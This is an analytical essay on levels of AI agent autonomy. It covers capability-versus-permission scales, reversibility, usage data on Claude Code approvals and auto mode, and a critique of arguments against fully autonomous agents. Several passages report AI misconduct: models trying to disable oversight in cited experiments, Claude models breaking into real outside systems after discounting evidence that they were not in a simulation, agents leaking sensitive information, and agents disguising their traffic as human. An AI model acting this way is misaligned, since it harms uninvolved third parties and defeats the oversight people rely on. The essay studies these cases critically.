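Measuring an agent's level is harder. Feng and colleagues suggest using their assisted evaluation, which measures the least human help an agent needs to reach a target success rate. If a developer improves the model and changes nothing else, the agent may need less help and get a higher level, although nobody has decided to give it more freedom. The measure therefore depends on capability, which it was supposed to exclude. Lassiter and Bent note that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so the problem is common.

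### Capability and permission on separate scales

A company with many agents needs a routine way to decide what each may do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe one for the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. They use one scale for what a system can do and another for what the company allows it to do:

| Capability | What the system can do | Highest permission | What people do at that permission |
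|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Recognise patterns or return a result when called | A1 | Start each task and correct any errors |
| C2 | Reason well enough to give advice | A2 | Give instructions and carry out every action |
| C3 | Plan and use tools to complete a defined task | A3 | Supervise, and approve actions or be able to reverse them |
| C4 | Pursue a goal through an open-ended series of steps | A4 | Set goals and limits, and deal with exceptions |
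| C5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes | A5 | Set policies in advance |

Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which limits the permissions they can consider. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, based on the possible harm, whether people could reverse it and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower permission. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

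An ExxonMobil system looks for gaps in live drilling sensor data. When somebody asks it to find and fix the gaps, a supervising agent passes the request to one agent that finds them and another that reads the logs to work out the cause. It then starts a job that fills in the missing data. Each agent is at C3, but together they break a goal into steps and pursue it, so the reviewers put the whole system at C4.

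That would allow A4, at which nobody supervises the individual steps. ExxonMobil chose A3 instead, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that other systems depend on. At A3, a supervisor approves consequential actions and can reverse them. Zheng and colleagues consider this safe enough because staff can check the results independently and undo the repairs. The company could also have chosen A2, at which the system recommends repairs and staff carry them out.

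A second system advises engineers on oil and gas wells. It is at C3, but ExxonMobil allows it only to give advice. Installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo, and interpreting the evidence often takes engineering judgement.

These cases show a company giving systems less autonomy than they are capable of using. Yet the highest autonomy level the table permits rises by one with each level of capability. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope. The table allows this if, for example, a C3 system operates at A3 while a C4 system stays at A2. But a spam filter, which mainly recognises patterns, would probably be at C1 and so could go no higher than A1, where a person starts every task. In practice, spam filters sort mail all day without anyone asking them to, and few people would want to change that.

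The table therefore ties permission to capability more closely than the text does. The procedure also appears to start at the highest permission a system qualifies for and work down, so reviewers need a reason to restrict the system. But Zheng and colleagues expect most systems to stay between A1 and A3, and ask for much stronger justification for A4 and A5. They call the gap between capability and permission a deliberate choice, not a deficiency, though they also write of "autonomy advancement" as safeguards improve.

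### Whether an action can be undone

Both of ExxonMobil's decisions depended partly on whether staff could undo a mistake. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, by Damir Safin and Dian Balta of the German research institute fortiss, treats this separately from who approves an action. The paper uses Feng and colleagues' five user roles for autonomy and adds five levels for range of action, called agency. At the lowest level, the system works only with text it is given. In the middle, it can read outside sources but not change them. At level 4 it can make changes that are easy to correct, such as drafts, and at level 5 it can take actions that are harder to reverse, such as payments and final submissions.

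Safin and Balta argue that whether people can reverse an action depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. If an email assistant needs its owner's approval to send a message, the owner may notice that it is addressed to the wrong client. But if the owner approves it anyway, the client receives it, just as if the assistant had sent it alone, and the approval does nothing to reverse that.

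This gives designers other ways to reduce risk. An agent can scan new legislation and post summaries with hardly any supervision if it can't alter official records. If it needs to alter them, it can write a draft that takes effect only when somebody confirms it. An email program that holds each message for ten minutes before sending it works similarly.

Safin and Balta give the example of a system that sorts a public-sector organisation's incoming documents and emails each one to the right department. The designers considered having an expert confirm every item before the system sent it. They dropped this check as the system became more accurate, and experts now see only the items whose classification is uncertain. This was reasonable when a mistake meant a misdirected receipt, but the designers were still giving the system more permission as it became more capable. Safin and Balta insist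 that low autonomy is often intentional and not a deficiency. Still, they call the combination of high autonomy and a wide range of action the "theoretical high-value target", and the designers of the sorting system set out to move towards it.

It is also not always obvious which actions are reversible. Safin and Balta count the system's emails as reversible because recipients can notice a mistake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Both can be right, since a colleague can forward a misdirected receipt but a customer can't unread a confidential message. Reversibility thus depends on the recipient as well as the kind of action.

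### How people use the choice

Anthropic's study is the most detailed evidence on how much autonomy people give agents. It covers millions of interactions from two sources. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, though mostly those of programmers. They also examined the more varied products that other companies build on Claude, but there they could see only individual actions. Claude classified the interactions, which protected users' privacy but meant that nobody could check the classifications against the underlying data.

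The researchers timed how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Long unattended runs were rare. Half of the runs lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

The increase was smooth, although Anthropic released new models during the period. Anthropic reasons that if capability alone determined autonomy, each release should have produced a jump. This supports Feng and colleagues, because it suggests that users' trust, their choice of tasks and product design also matter. Run length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, though, since a faster model can do the same work unsupervised in less time.

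New users let about 20% of their sessions run without approving any actions, and users with 750 sessions do this more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of Claude's working stretches compared with 5% for new users, but they still leave about 91% of those stretches uninterrupted.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The approval figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing than most from the start to let an agent run on its own.

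How autonomously an agent acts depends on more than the user's permission. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that had wide permissions and ways to schedule their own work but rarely used them. The agents mostly asked for detailed instructions, even when a person had told them to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may partly explain this.

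People also seem to keep some decisions while giving up others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An expert's instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Researchers at Stanford studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic, they found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations, but in over half, people delegated consequential work, which affects others or is hard to undo.

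Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise a "deployment overhang". The term makes people's restraint sound like a delay in adoption. Part of the evidence for the gap is an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. A user might reasonably choose to keep supervising an agent that fails at half of such tasks.

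*HERA* (2026) gives the clearest example of a free choice. It describes an agent in a physics laboratory that measures quantum devices in one of two modes. In the first, the agent writes each step of the measurement and the operator runs it. In the second, the agent runs the steps itself. The operator completes the safety checks, grants autonomy with an agreed phrase and can withdraw it at any time. The agent never changes a safety limit, and it returns to the first mode if it identifies a possible danger. In one session it stopped because of leakage, and continued only after the operator had judged the leakage acceptable and granted autonomy again.

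### When approval becomes a habit

A person can choose to approve every action and then stop reading what the agent proposes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and many stopped paying close attention over time, which the company calls "approval fatigue". By August, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%.

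A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they evidently think about some of the agent's proposals. The difference may just be that plans give people more to disagree about, but in a test that Anthropic paid for, people missed most of the dangerous commands.

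*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if reviewers approve proposals out of habit, an agent's real autonomy is higher than the policy states. It recommends checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. An organisation can also plant a faulty proposal, block it from taking effect and see whether the reviewer notices. Without such checks, a bank might believe that its agent is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' ladder when routine approval means it is at level 5 in practice.

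### Defaults and competition

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by changing Claude Code's default mode. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would run in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user about all of them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking. Users can choose another mode, and administrators can set a default for their organisation or turn auto mode off.

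So users still have a choice, but many people keep the default. The February study noted that the old default required manual approval, so part of the rise with experience may reflect people changing a setting that never suited them. The new default instead favors running without approval. If most sessions in 2027 run without human approval, that will partly reflect Anthropic's choice of default, not only what users want.

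The change can also add oversight, because auto mode is stricter than switching off the permission checks, which is how a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began in June 2026. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

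Competition makes it harder for a developer to keep autonomy low. In its announcement, Anthropic reports safety tests, but it also says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and it compares Claude Code with OpenAI's rival product, Codex. The 25% figure may partly reflect which customers chose auto mode, but it still gives managers a reason to allow more autonomy and competing developers a reason to offer it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI presents its own staff's heavy use of agents as a preview of what other organisations will do. Such forecasts may make customers who adopt agents more cautiously think they are falling behind.

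None of this shows that a company has given an agent more autonomy than it thought wise. But a developer that prefers level 3 may not be able to stay there if customers leave for a rival at level 4. Feng and colleagues discuss trade-offs between usefulness, efficiency, accountability and cost, but not how a single company can resist pressure from competitors.

### Who chooses and who bears the cost

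*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to place 30 widely used agents on Feng and colleagues' ladder. Chat assistants that wait for the user after each request were mostly at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents were at levels 4 and 5. Once Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, starts a task, the user can't easily steer it until it finishes. On business platforms, staff closely control an agent while setting it up, but it may then run at levels 3 to 5, starting work whenever an email arrives or a database changes.

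Different people therefore make the choice in different cases:

| Agent | Who sets its autonomy | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' research agent | Developer | Developer |
| ExxonMobil's data agent | Deploying organisation | The same organisation, as its safeguards or circumstances change |
| Public-sector document sorter | Its designers, within the organisation's rules | Designers; experts decide only the uncertain items |
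| Quantum laboratory agent | User | User, at any time; the agent can also hand back control |
| Claude Code | Developer, through the default | User or employer |
| Comet | Developer | Developer; the user decides whether to start a task |
| Agents built on HubSpot's business platform | Deploying business; the platform requires approval by default | Deploying business |

Users may not realise they are choosing a level of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Agent can answer a question or take actions on websites from the same chat window, so a user may not expect a request to have real consequences. The developer of a business platform can't foresee every use, and the business using it can't inspect the model.

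People outside a deployment have no say in how much autonomy its agent gets. Someone who receives an agent's mistaken email didn't decide how closely its owner should supervise it. Of the 30 agents, 21 had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were AI, and six made their web traffic look like a person's. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself. *Agents of Chaos* distinguishes an agent's owner from the other people who deal with it, and in its tests some agents disclosed sensitive information.

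This is a serious problem for a reply based on choice. The owner of an email assistant saves time on every message it sends alone, while much of the harm from bad messages falls on other people. An owner who weighs only their own gains and losses will tend to allow more autonomy than is good for everyone. The same applies to a company, unless its reviewers count harm to outsiders or the law makes the company pay for it. An autonomy certificate could impose a limit from outside, but a product with adjustable settings would need a certificate for its highest setting, which would reveal little about how most owners use the product.

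### A reply that agrees with the critics

People can choose how much autonomy to give AI in each deployment, so more capable AI does not have to end up working alone. ExxonMobil's data agent could do more on its own than the company allows, and an operator in the quantum laboratory can take back control during a session.

This reply doesn't refute the premise that people read the levels as progress. Feng and colleagues observe that companies, developers and the press often promote autonomy as a paradigm shift. They present deliberate choice as the alternative to thinking of autonomy as inevitable, which they would have little reason to do if nobody thought of it that way.

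Feng and colleagues' advice is also close to what several critics recommend. The Defense Science Board wanted designers to divide the work between people and machines differently for each function and phase of a mission. The historian David Mindell wants operators to vary a machine's autonomy from moment to moment. Feng and colleagues keep the numbered levels to record how much autonomy is chosen.

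Whether the numbered levels help people choose how much autonomy to allow remains disputed. They can help, since ExxonMobil's reviewers used them to justify stopping below the highest level available. But even authors who carefully separate permission from capability tend to describe more autonomy as an advance, and companies that sell agents have good commercial reasons to do the same.

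## The 2025 argument that fully autonomous agents should not be developed

Even if people can choose how much autonomy each agent gets, there may be a level that nobody should choose. Mitchell and colleagues argued in February 2025 that the top level of their own ladder is one. If they are right, the critique's fourth premise, that the top level is not a good goal, holds at least for AI agents.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues against the top level of autonomy but supports the wide adoption of agent levels. The original abstract mentioned levels, but the October 2025 revision replaced it with one that doesn't.

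The February text makes its case in roughly four steps:

1. With each step up the ladder, people give up some control to the system.
2. The more control people give up, the greater the risks to them.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would make up for those risks.
4. Semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

### Who controls the program

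The ladder ranks agents by who controls the flow of the program. Suppose a shop uses a language model to deal with customers' emails. The five levels might look like this:

| Level | What people control | What the model controls | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Everything | Nothing | The model summarises each email for the staff |
| Router | How each function works | When it runs | The model decides whether an email is a complaint or an order, and the program follows the matching steps |
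| Tool call | Which functions run | How they run | The model fills in the refund form, including the amount |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions exist | Which to use, when and how | The model looks up the order, checks the stock, writes to the customer and carries on until it judges the matter closed |
| Fully autonomous agent | Nothing | Everything | The model writes and runs a new program, for example to search old orders in a way no developer had provided for |

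People give up this kind of control as they go down the table, but they have other kinds. The shop could have an employee read each new program before it runs, or run the programs on a computer with no access to customers' money. Either precaution would leave the people in the shop with a good deal of control, even though the system would still be at the top level.

Mitchell and colleagues adapted the ladder from a December 2024 Hugging Face post introducing smolagents, a library for building agents. A software engineering blog, *Agents, agents, better agents…*, reproduces the original table, which rates agents out of three stars and gives all three to a model that controls its own iteration. The February paper rates them out of four and gives the fourth star for creating and running new code. So the level they oppose seems to be one they added, much as SAE added Level 5 on top of the German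 driving scheme. They can reasonably add a level in order to argue against it, but they then need to defend calling it "fully autonomous".

### The review of 14 values

Mitchell and colleagues base the second step, that risk rises as people give up control, on statements about agents collected from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They grouped the recurring selling points under 14 values and judged how the benefits and risks for each value change from one level of autonomy to the next.

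They describe three patterns. A risk is inherent if it comes from the underlying model and is present at every level. It is amplified if more autonomy makes it worse. The relationship is countervailing if more autonomy brings both risks and opportunities. The main text sorts the values like this:

| Effect of more autonomy | Values |
|---|---|
| Amplifies risk | Accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust, truthfulness |
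| Brings both risks and opportunities | Assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance, sustainability |

Seven of the 14 also carry inherent risks. Accuracy is one of them, because language models produce false statements that look right. In a simple processor, such a mistake is a wrong sentence that somebody can correct. In a tool call, it may lead to the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent, each mistake can cause the next. A fully autonomous agent may end up doing something unrelated to what people wanted. Efficiency, by contrast, can improve with autonomy, since an accurate agent saves more time the more it does alone, but an inaccurate one leaves its user with many connected errors to find and fix.

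"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" focuses most on safety and describes several ways agents can cause harm. Steps that are harmless individually can do damage in combination. An agent may create a process that gets around a guardrail, since guardrails cover only what their designers thought of. An agent that uses the same on-screen interface as a person, logged in to its user's accounts, can delete files or spend money without triggering any warning, because its actions look like the user's. Harms can also lead to further harms. If an outsider hijacks an agent and makes it leak confidential information, criminals can use that information to choose their next targets.

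All of this is plausible, but the review doesn't measure risk. It contains no accident rates and doesn't compare agents at different levels of autonomy doing the same job. Much of the material about benefits comes from companies that sell agents, and the ratings are the reviewers' own judgements. Two of the ratings are also inconsistent, since the main text says that more autonomy has mixed effects on equity and amplifies the risks of humanlikeness, while the appendix reverses the two ratings.

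The number of values with rising risks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the values overlap. Trust is listed mainly because people may trust an agent that is inaccurate, insecure or unsafe, and accuracy, security and safety are each listed separately. A few of the appendix's claims about the top level are too strong. One is that there is no way to establish that a fully autonomous agent is trustworthy. But people can read and test a program that an agent has written, which is more than they can do with many human decisions.

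In the February text, Mitchell and colleagues call their list a "starting point for ethical deliberation". It works well as one because it helps developers see where to look for trouble, but they can't use it to estimate how much more trouble to expect at one level than at the level below.

### Whether full autonomy has no clear benefit

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that they find no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents, but their appendix lists several possible benefits, including complete automation of complex processes and breakthroughs on environmental problems. They presumably mean that none of these is certain or large enough to justify the risks. To show that, they would have to compare the top level with the one below it, which their review doesn't do. The last step gains very little if a multi-step agent with a good set of tools can do nearly everything a code-writing agent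 can, but otherwise people would be giving something up by stopping before it.

In philosophy, an agent is usually something that acts for reasons, based on beliefs and desires. If AI systems were agents in that sense, acting freely might be worth something to them, which would be a reason to let them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that AI systems are not known to have such mental states, so no benefit of this kind offsets the risks. That seems fair, but it doesn't address benefits to people.

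Autonomy most obviously benefits people when there is no time to ask them what to do. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, gives the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action and which has to avoid accidents in a fraction of a second. The paper acknowledges that the car needs considerable autonomy and that this reduces human control.

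But the taxi doesn't need full autonomy as the February ladder defines it. The passenger gives it a destination, its makers set the constraints, and the car works out how to get there without writing new code. By that standard, a car with nobody at the wheel could be semi-autonomous, so Mitchell and colleagues could approve of it. Their paper therefore doesn't support the objection that driving ladders lead to cars without drivers.

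### Why the line falls at the last level

A steady rise in risk from level to level doesn't show that the last level is the one to forbid, because it is equally a reason to prefer a router to a tool call. Justifying a ban on only the top level requires either a standard for how much risk is acceptable, which the paper doesn't give, or a reason to expect risk to jump at that level.

The paper's best argument for drawing the line at full autonomy is about security, because it rests on something that changes only at the last level. At the first four levels, developers decide what code an agent can use, so they can build in protections, such as blocking communication with third parties. At the last level, the agent can write its own code and cause security breaches that its developers never foresaw.

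The argument has two weaknesses. First, agents below the top level can also surprise their developers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account to make purchases could drain the account, which requires only the ability to make payments. Second, developers can greatly reduce the risk from code they haven't seen by running it on an isolated computer with no internet connection and nothing valuable on it. How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on its range of action, which the ladder doesn't rank.

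Others see danger even below full autonomy. Feng and colleagues, who cite the February paper among their reasons for concern, note that Anthropic's safety policy already associated "low-level autonomous capabilities" with significantly higher risk.

The preference for semi-autonomous agents also lacks detail. The category covers everything from a router that sorts emails to an agent that runs a long project with a fixed set of tools. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the balance of risk and benefit depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and what the people involved do. A hospital would want to know all three before buying an agent, but it couldn't determine any of them from the label "semi-autonomous".

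### The nuclear false alarm

In their conclusion, Mitchell and colleagues describe an incident from 1980, when American computer systems falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war. People then compared the different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a lesson about the danger of handing control to autonomous systems.

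The example is a good lesson about irreversible actions, but it has little to do with the top of the paper's ladder. The computers displayed information and left the decisions to people, so they would rank at or near the bottom. If somebody had wired those displays directly to the missiles, the result could have been a catastrophe without any machine writing code. The example supports keeping people in charge of certain actions, whatever the software's level of autonomy.

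The 1980 incident also shows that people who check a system's output need information from another source. The officers could compare one warning system with another, so they didn't have to rely on the alarm alone. An employee who approves an agent's proposals based on the agent's own summary is much less likely to catch a mistake.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* examines three other close calls, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and two episodes in the autumn of 1983. In each, someone's judgement proved better than the military doctrine of the day. The article warns against assuming that people will always show such restraint, and acknowledges that AI may give them useful information. The surviving record is also likely to make human judgement look more reliable than it is, because if it had failed in one of these crises, there might be nobody left to write about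 it.

### Three meanings of "fully autonomous"

The February text uses "full autonomy" in at least three ways. In the table of levels, a fully autonomous agent creates and runs new code. In the introduction, such an agent can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". In a passage on autonomous weapons, full autonomy means that people have given up all control.

Coding agents write code and run it, if only to test it, so fully autonomous agents as the table defines them are now ordinary office software. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) attributes that figure to a securities filing by Anthropic. The company's engineers are still involved, but they increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to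 about 88% of code changes there, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

One figure measures who wrote the code, and the other, from a different company, measures whether a person took part. Still, they show that an agent can write and run code all day under human direction. Banning every agent that does so would stop a large part of the software industry's daily work. The roughly 12% of DeepMind's changes that needed no human steering are closer to what worries the critics, though even there the company decides where the agents work and what they can access.

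Mitchell and colleagues are very unlikely to have wanted such a broad ban. They took their levels from a Hugging Face post that describes smolagents as "simple agents that write actions in code" (quoted in *Agents, agents, better agents…*). On the broadest reading, they were asking Hugging Face, their own employer, to withdraw smolagents only weeks after launching it. They also thank Aymeric Roucher, who co-wrote the post, for his contributions to their paper.

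The definition in the introduction is more sensible, but it depends on what counts as a constraint. A programmer can tell an agent to leave the customer database alone, or can run it on a machine with no connection to the database. The agent could ignore the instruction, but it can't reach the database without a connection. The February definition covers systems that are "capable of" going beyond their constraints, so an agent restrained only by an instruction may already be fully autonomous. Many coding agents would then count as fully autonomous at some times and not at others, depending on how someone had set up the computer.

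If full autonomy means that people have given up all control, the conclusion is much easier to accept but rules out very little, because even at the top of Feng and colleagues' ladder, the user has an emergency off switch.

### The two alternative views

Mitchell and colleagues consider two views that differ from theirs. The first, which they attribute to most scholarship and marketing on the subject, is that there is no need to distinguish levels of agent. They answer that this has left people confused about what an AI agent is, and that separate levels make it possible to single out full autonomy as the problem.

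That answers people who haven't thought about levels, but not those who have and want to get rid of them. The Defense Science Board and other critics hold that the levels themselves mislead people, a possibility the February text doesn't discuss. It deserved a paragraph, because the ladder gives four stars out of four to the agents the text says should not be built, and people are used to hotel and restaurant ratings in which more stars are better.

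Others think fully autonomous agents would be worth building, and hope they would help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error. Some also think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be fully autonomous by nature, in which case banning full autonomy would mean giving up whatever AGI might do about climate change, hunger or economic growth.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anybody develops AGI, people should always keep some control over it. They deny that AGI has to be fully autonomous, and Morris and colleagues, whose levels of AGI separate capability from autonomy, would agree. The reply is a good answer to the claim that the benefits of AGI require full autonomy. It doesn't address the harder objection, which rests on the hope that machines would correct human errors, because a person who can overrule a machine can overrule it when it is right.

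### Agents that set their own objectives

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, a July 2025 position paper from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, reaches a similar conclusion about a different kind of system. It ranks AI systems by how they handle objectives, using three levels from a 1990 model. At level 1 a system achieves the objectives people set, at level 2 it can adapt to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it can develop its own objectives. The paper defines full autonomy as level 3 without responsible human oversight.

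The two papers can classify the same agent differently. A coding agent that writes a new program to fix the bug it was asked to fix is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' ladder, but somebody else set its objective. An email assistant that decided by itself to campaign for its owner's promotion would have its own objective, though it might do nothing more than send emails.

The Luleå researchers offer 12 arguments. The one they consider most serious is that an AI could replace the goal people gave it with one that harms humanity, and they cite experiments in which leading models tried to disable oversight after being strongly nudged to pursue a goal. This argument depends on what happens at level 3, but most of the others concern problems that arise even in systems with no objectives of their own, such as social bias, job losses, poisoned training data and users' blind trust. The researchers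 even say that level 2 is enough for an existential threat if the AI is a weapon and nobody responsible is overseeing it, so their case depends mostly on the lack of oversight.

The paper's definition of full autonomy makes its conclusion hard to reject and also hard to apply. The definition excludes an AI that sets its own objectives under responsible oversight, so the paper doesn't oppose such an AI. It leaves developers and others in each field to decide what responsible oversight involves, and most of the disagreement would be about that.

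Some of the paper's evidence has little to do with autonomy. It cites OECD figures on AI incidents reported in the press, which stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose sharply from February 2023 to more than 600. ChatGPT had come out a few months before, so many more people were using AI and many more journalists were writing about it. The paper doesn't show that the systems in these incidents were setting their own objectives.

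The Luleå researchers also answer six counterarguments. One is that people are a bottleneck and society would advance faster without them in the loop. They reply that removing people makes them redundant and takes away their sense of worth. For similar reasons, they would keep human oversight even where full automation was possible and profitable, partly to give workers time to learn new skills. This argument would still apply to an AI that never made a mistake, unlike an argument from risk.

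Another counterargument comes from Kant's idea that being autonomous means acting on universal moral principles, so a truly autonomous AI would have to be ethical. The researchers answer that people are autonomous and often behave badly. A follower of Kant would say that people who behave badly aren't acting autonomously, so the two sides seem to be using the word differently. The reply still matters in practice, because nobody knows how to build an AI that is autonomous only in Kant's sense.

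The July paper doesn't provide independent support for the claim that risk rises with autonomy, because it cites Mitchell and colleagues for it.

### Conditions and liability instead of a ban

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who rate autonomy as one of four dimensions of an agent, say in their April 2025 paper that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless three conditions all hold: the system's effects on the world are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned (it reliably does what people intend), and its capabilities are significantly limited. They cite Mitchell and colleagues in a footnote to this passage.

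A program that plays a board game against itself might meet these conditions, but one that runs a power station would not, however well it behaved, because its effects would reach everyone on the grid. Similarly, their ratings for an agent's effects give comprehensive control over a simulated environment 3 out of 5 and comprehensive control over a physical one 5, which calls for the most rigorous oversight.

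For most commercial agents the practical result is close to a ban, because an agent that can't affect anything outside a simulation isn't much use to a business. The conditions leave much more room for research. A laboratory could let a limited, well-aligned agent write and run any code inside a sealed simulation. The containment condition also covers what an agent can affect, which Mitchell and colleagues' ladder leaves out because it focuses on who writes the agent's code.

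A policy brief from interface, a European think tank, uses liability to address its top level of autonomy, level 5, where agents decide on and carry out tasks with minimal human intervention. Since users have less control at that level, developers and providers would bear more of the liability when something went wrong. According to the brief, this should encourage them to build better controls, such as live monitoring and approval steps. But liability still lets a company go ahead if it is willing to pay for the damage, which is reasonable for misdirected parcels but not for harms that money can't repair.

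These definitions give different answers about one common arrangement, in which a coding agent runs its own code on a sealed computer and an engineer reviews the results:

| Definition | What it requires | Is this coding agent fully autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues, table of levels | Creates and runs new code | Yes |
| Mitchell and colleagues, introduction | Can write and run code beyond predefined constraints | No, if the seal holds |
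| *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* | Develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Performs all tasks without oversight or control | No |
| interface, level 5 | Decides on and carries out tasks with minimal human intervention | Depends on how much the engineer does |

### What the 2026 incidents add

Mitchell and colleagues' account of agents bypassing their guardrails was mostly hypothetical, but some of it has since happened. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their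 surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

These cases are better evidence than a list of possible harms. They show that a constraint can be missing without anyone noticing, that the agent may not compensate by being careful, and that an experiment can harm people who have no part in it. They support the February text's call for new ways to verify that agents stay within their intended limits.

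The four incidents don't show that risk rises steadily with autonomy. Anthropic wasn't comparing agents at different levels of autonomy, and an accident rate can't be calculated without a count of the tests that went well. Tests of hacking ability also differ from ordinary use because the models are told to attack systems. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, so they were not fully autonomous by the July paper's definition, which requires an AI to develop its own objectives.

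It is harder to say whether the models were fully autonomous in the February introduction's sense. The testers meant to confine them to a simulation, but no barrier was in place, and the models acted outside it. If the definition depends on what an agent can actually reach, a wrong network setting can make a semi-autonomous agent fully autonomous without anyone deciding to develop one.

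## Arguments that full autonomy is worth aiming for

Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents. Others think removing the human operator often improves the result, and a few would like to remove people from every job. If they are right, the critique's fourth premise is wrong, and it matters much less that ladders make full autonomy look like the goal.

The arguments for full autonomy support different versions of it, and showing that a limited version is a good idea doesn't show that broader ones are. A driverless taxi in Phoenix is fully autonomous within fixed operating conditions. A Level 5 car would be fully autonomous on every road, and an economy run by machines would extend autonomy far beyond driving.

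### Whether a person improves the result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested the intuition that a person and an AI together should do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well the AI did it alone and how well they did it together.

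The three researchers converted the results into 370 effect sizes using Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), reduced slightly to correct for small samples. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. A positive number in the table means the combination did better.

| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
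|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two alone, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two alone, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two alone, where that was the people | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

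On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Most of the evidence comes from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed a gain, but it could be due to chance because there were only 34 effect sizes. Results were still significantly better for creation tasks than for decision tasks.

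How good people were at the task relative to the AI made a large difference. One research team gave people the same kind of AI advice on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. At identifying birds in photographs, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

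This is a good argument for taking people out of some tasks, and it should apply to more tasks as AI improves. In *AutoAnalysis*, a later study of generative AI, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone. In those, the combination fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, somewhat more than in 2024. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the details may contain mistakes.

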